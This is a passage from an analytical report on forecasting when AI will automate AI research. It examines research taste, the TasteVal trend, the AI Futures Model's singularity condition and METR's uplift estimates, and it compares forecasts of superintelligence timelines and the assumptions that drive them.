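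Anthropic could separate the two explanations with its own records. It could compare experiments from 2025 and 2026 on similar problems and measure how much compute each useful finding took, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of experiments has grown but each finding takes as much compute as before, faster coding and extra chips are enough to explain the speed-up. If findings now take much less compute, people or models are choosing experiments better, and the record of who proposed each experiment would show which.

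## Turning the measurements into a forecast

Forecasters who include research taste have to express it as a number and choose how fast that number grows. They set the growth rate by judgement before Jaffe and Sherburn measured a trend by comparing models with experts on small experiments. The choice matters because, in one of the most detailed forecasting models, taste largely determines whether progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over all the research.

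### AI 2027 and its successor

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which a company automates all its coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

Faster coding alone could not take the scenario that far. *TastyBench*, a later test of research judgement, quotes the explanation that without better selection of experiments, progress would run into "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". Once code is plentiful, a company with a fixed number of chips has to learn more from each experiment.

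AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. Two of its forecasters estimated that the first superhuman coder would already have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier company.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model. Under the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the predicted date of the first superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help research before then. The old calculation had mistakenly assumed that doubling research effort would double the growth rate forever, as if ideas never got harder to find. Another year came from counting experiment compute, which the old calculation left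 out.

The new model has three main milestones. An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs people for AI R&D. Superintelligence exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks, by twice as much as those people exceed the median professional.

### Taste among researchers

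In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best of a thousand researchers has a taste of 3.7. The best researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

In the model, each doubling of an AI's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, moves it up the same scale by a fixed fraction of a standard deviation. The rule continues past the best human, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 50. Kwa, in a comment on the model, had no idea whether such a researcher could find ideas 50 times better. The modellers support the rule partly with a survey that had 12 responses and covered only the human range.

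Kwa also criticised how the model combines the taste of a company's researchers. The model replaces everyone whose taste is worse than the AI's with the AI, then takes the average. In a company of 1,000 people with the assumed spread, average taste is about 1.09, and the three best researchers supply about 1 per cent of the total. When the AI reaches median taste, it replaces the weaker half, and the average rises to 1.23.

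But the best researchers often set the direction for everyone else. If those three people choose all the projects, the company's taste is closer to 3.7 than to 1.09, and an AI with median taste adds almost nothing. The benefit comes later and more suddenly, when the AI has better taste than the people in charge. Averaging therefore understates how much a few people contribute and overstates how much mediocre AI taste helps. One of the modellers replied that they had meant to change the averaging but had run out of time.

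The criticism applies to the period when people and AI share the work. It does not change the growth rate after AI has passed everyone, because the company's taste is then the AI's taste.

### The taste-only singularity

In the AI Futures Model, a taste-only singularity occurs if, after full automation, better taste makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last, even with no more chips and no better coding.

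Write m for the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β, as in Jones's equation, for how quickly ideas get harder to find. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, better taste makes research 2^m times as productive, while harder ideas make it 2^β times as difficult. Growth speeds up if m is larger than β. Each doubling of taste then takes b times as long as the one before, where

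b = 2^(β/m − 1).

Lifland's median settings in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which makes b about 1.2. Each doubling would take about 20 per cent longer than the last, so there would be no singularity. But the settings were very uncertain, and b was below 1 in 38 per cent of simulations. In 17 per cent, progress accelerated at least as strongly as in *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

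The word "singularity" is a slight exaggeration, since the model limits how good taste can get. A simulation without a singularity can still reach superintelligence, because companies keep buying chips. According to Kwa, the middle simulation took five years to go from an automated coder to superintelligence.

The modellers estimated m from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks. *Research is exploration*, another comment on the model, suggests that researchers' taste may lose value as the frontier moves. A researcher who knows which experiments are informative for today's models may have to relearn some of this for the next generation. If AI's taste goes out of date in the same way, m is lower than a test on today's problems would show.

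### Replacing a guess with the TasteVal trend

Jaffe and Sherburn took Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, in which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They changed that to 4.6 points, the rate on TasteVal since December 2025, and ran 10,000 simulations:

| Result | Taste doubles every 8 points | Every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
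| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The formula for b helps explain the jump. Because the probability was 51 per cent, the middle simulation was almost exactly on the threshold, with m about equal to β. Changing 8 points to 4.6 makes m about 1.74 times as large, so b falls from about 1 to 2^(0.575 − 1) = 0.74. At that value, if one doubling takes six months, the next takes about four and a half months and the one after that a little over three.

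The result is just as sensitive to slower improvement in taste. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points. If taste returned to that rate, each doubling in the same middle simulation would take almost twice as long as the last. The benchmark moves the best estimate a long way from the 8 points that Kokotajlo had already assumed, but the 95 per cent interval for the recent rate, 3.1 to 8.8 points, still includes 8.

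The substitution also assumes that a doubling on TasteVal means the same as a doubling of taste in the forecasting model. Jaffe and Sherburn treat doubling experimental taste as equivalent to doubling the compute for experiments. But in the AI Futures Model, doubling that compute gives at most 2^0.65 = 1.57 times as much research, because extra experiments have diminishing returns. With that conversion, taste doubles every 7.1 points or more, close to Kokotajlo's 8.

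A good reply is that TasteVal measures time on a single chip, and finishing every experiment in half the time is worth more than running twice as many at once. The right figure is 4.6 points if a multiplier of 2 makes a whole research programme twice as fast, which depends on whether the time savings on 40-hour tasks carry over to projects lasting months.

Problem selection also has to improve as quickly as experimental taste, but the weak evidence available suggests that it lags. On the other hand, companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste, so the trend could steepen if they start. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead also helped design TasteVal. This probably made the benchmark more relevant to their forecasting model, but it means the benchmark and the forecast are not fully independent.

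### When taste is enough to sustain acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues give a second way to use the trend. Under their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 15 per cent. Their calculation leaves out research taste. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, it raises the effective amount of experiment compute by

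ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point.

That almost equals the requirement, but experiment compute is only one input to research. AI researchers also have to run on chips, and they get more done with the same compute as models improve. Write γ for that improvement per point, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. Jaffe and Sherburn's figures then correspond to the condition

0.151 × share spent on experiments + γ × share spent on AI researchers > 0.154.

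The shares are of total research spending, including what the company pays people. The condition gives these minimum values of γ:

| Experiments | AI researchers | Human researchers | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.16 |
| 90% | 10% | none | 0.18 |
| 20% | 47% | 33% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 0.47 |

Without human researchers, how spending is divided between experiments and AI researchers hardly matters, because taste provides almost all of what the experiments' share has to contribute. If γ is above about 0.21, the condition holds even when experiments take 95 per cent of the spending. Most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for γ is above that value.

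If a third of the spending goes to people, that third adds nothing to the left side of the condition, because the number of people does not grow when models improve. Taste and AI researchers then have to make up the difference. They can do so only if γ is in the upper half of its range and experiments take no more than about 30 per cent of spending.

A company can't solve this by dismissing its researchers. The formula uses spending shares because they are supposed to reflect how much research depends on each input, and a company that still needs its researchers' judgement would lose it by dismissing them. With a third of spending on people and the rest on experiments, taste contributes only 0.10 per point, about two thirds of what is needed. By this calculation, better experimental taste could sustain acceleration after full automation but would probably be too weak to do so before then.

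Even the result for full automation is uncertain. At the slow end of TasteVal's interval, taste adds only 0.079 per point, and γ must exceed 0.23 if the split between experiments and AI researchers is even. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that γ does not already include the benefit of choosing better experiments. If it does, they have counted part of that benefit twice.

### Forecasts without a separate number for taste

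Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without measuring taste. In a report for Forethought, they compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the number of researchers in the field was growing, and found that software was probably improving faster. In their model, this means that once AI replaces the researchers, each improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next. They argue that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could create far better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

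Better taste would ease one of the two obstacles that give them reason for doubt, the limit set by a fixed supply of compute for experiments, but it would do little about the other, the months it takes to train a new model. In their comparison, they also credit human researchers with progress that growing compute helped to produce. When Ho and Whitfill counted both researchers and compute at OpenAI, they found a return to research just below 1 instead of clearly above it.

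Kwa's own forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), deliberately leaves out taste. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In the model, people do whatever AI can't yet do, so if AI can do half the tasks, people spend twice as much effort on each of the rest. If it can do 99 per cent, they spend a hundred times as much. Progress speeds up by less than the increase in effort, because extra labour has diminishing returns.

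The median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032, and most simulations produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research by 2035. So even without superhuman taste, very powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s if compute and algorithms keep improving quickly. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date, because the model took about 15 hours of work and is full of educated guesses. The model forecasts when AI will automate research, and Kwa warns that progress after that point could be faster if superhuman taste makes each experiment far more productive.

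One reason for building a simpler model was that a single setting in the original could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That setting controls whether METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially. By August 2026, the AI Futures Model gave more weight to how much AI speeds up coding. It had also added the time it takes to train a model on improved algorithms, which makes the very fastest outcomes less likely.

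### After METR's finding

METR gave forecasters a new starting point in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Cotra reasons that if researchers now do a year's work in about a month, better models will speed them up further, and they will produce the next models even sooner. Extrapolating from this gives a forecast of superintelligence within a year.

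Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and had not seen the redacted evidence behind METR's estimate. The argument also starts from a very rough estimate of 10 for uplift. If uplift has to quadruple every year to offset easy ideas running out sooner, it would have to reach 40 by November 2027 just to maintain today's pace, and rise even faster for progress to keep accelerating.

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in the spring and about 12 by the autumn. At face value, the rise is faster than fourfold growth a year, but the two surveys differed too much for it to count as a measured trend.

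Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put METR's estimate into several forecasts. They take it to mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher are:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
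| Extending the rise in software research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

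Several of the methods use the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The first method also relies on a small share of the simulations, since less than 4 per cent of even Kokotajlo's had a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. By keeping only the simulations that match, the team assumes that the model was right and an unlikely outcome occurred. The model may instead have the wrong structure, in which case nobody knows whether its fastest simulations can predict what comes next. The team looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no strong conclusion. Requiring the simulations to match an earlier speed-up of 1.2 in May as well makes the forecast later. METR's estimate could also be too high, in which case the model needs less correction.

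The forecasters have revised their forecasts in both directions within 20 months. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 per cent, and by November they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible, because AI can become useful to researchers sooner than expected while revenue or benchmark scores lag. But changes this large show how much each forecast depends on the newest evidence.

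People who know the same evidence still disagree. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Much of the difference between forecasts comes from the assumptions below. "Earlier" means that making the assumption brings the predicted date of superintelligence forward.

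| Assumption | Direction | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Taste keeps doubling every 4.6 ECI points | Earlier | Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points |
| A doubling on TasteVal doubles research output | Earlier | It may be worth only as much as twice the chips |
| Problem selection improves as fast as experimental taste | Earlier | TasteVal does not test problem selection |
| Results from one chip apply to large clusters | Unclear | Taste in running parallel experiments could grow faster or slower |
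| Companies do not start training directly for taste | Later | Direct training could steepen the trend |
| A company's taste is the average of its researchers' | Earlier | If a few people set the direction, AI helps little until it passes them |
| Research no longer depends on people | Earlier | If people take a third of spending, the feedback may be too weak |
| AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast | Earlier | METR's range allows a much smaller speed-up |
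| Data improve in step with algorithms | Earlier | A shortage of useful data would slow progress |
| AI does not speed up chip design and production | Later | More chips would allow more experiments and larger training runs |
| Nobody deliberately slows development | Earlier | Governments or companies could limit the pace |
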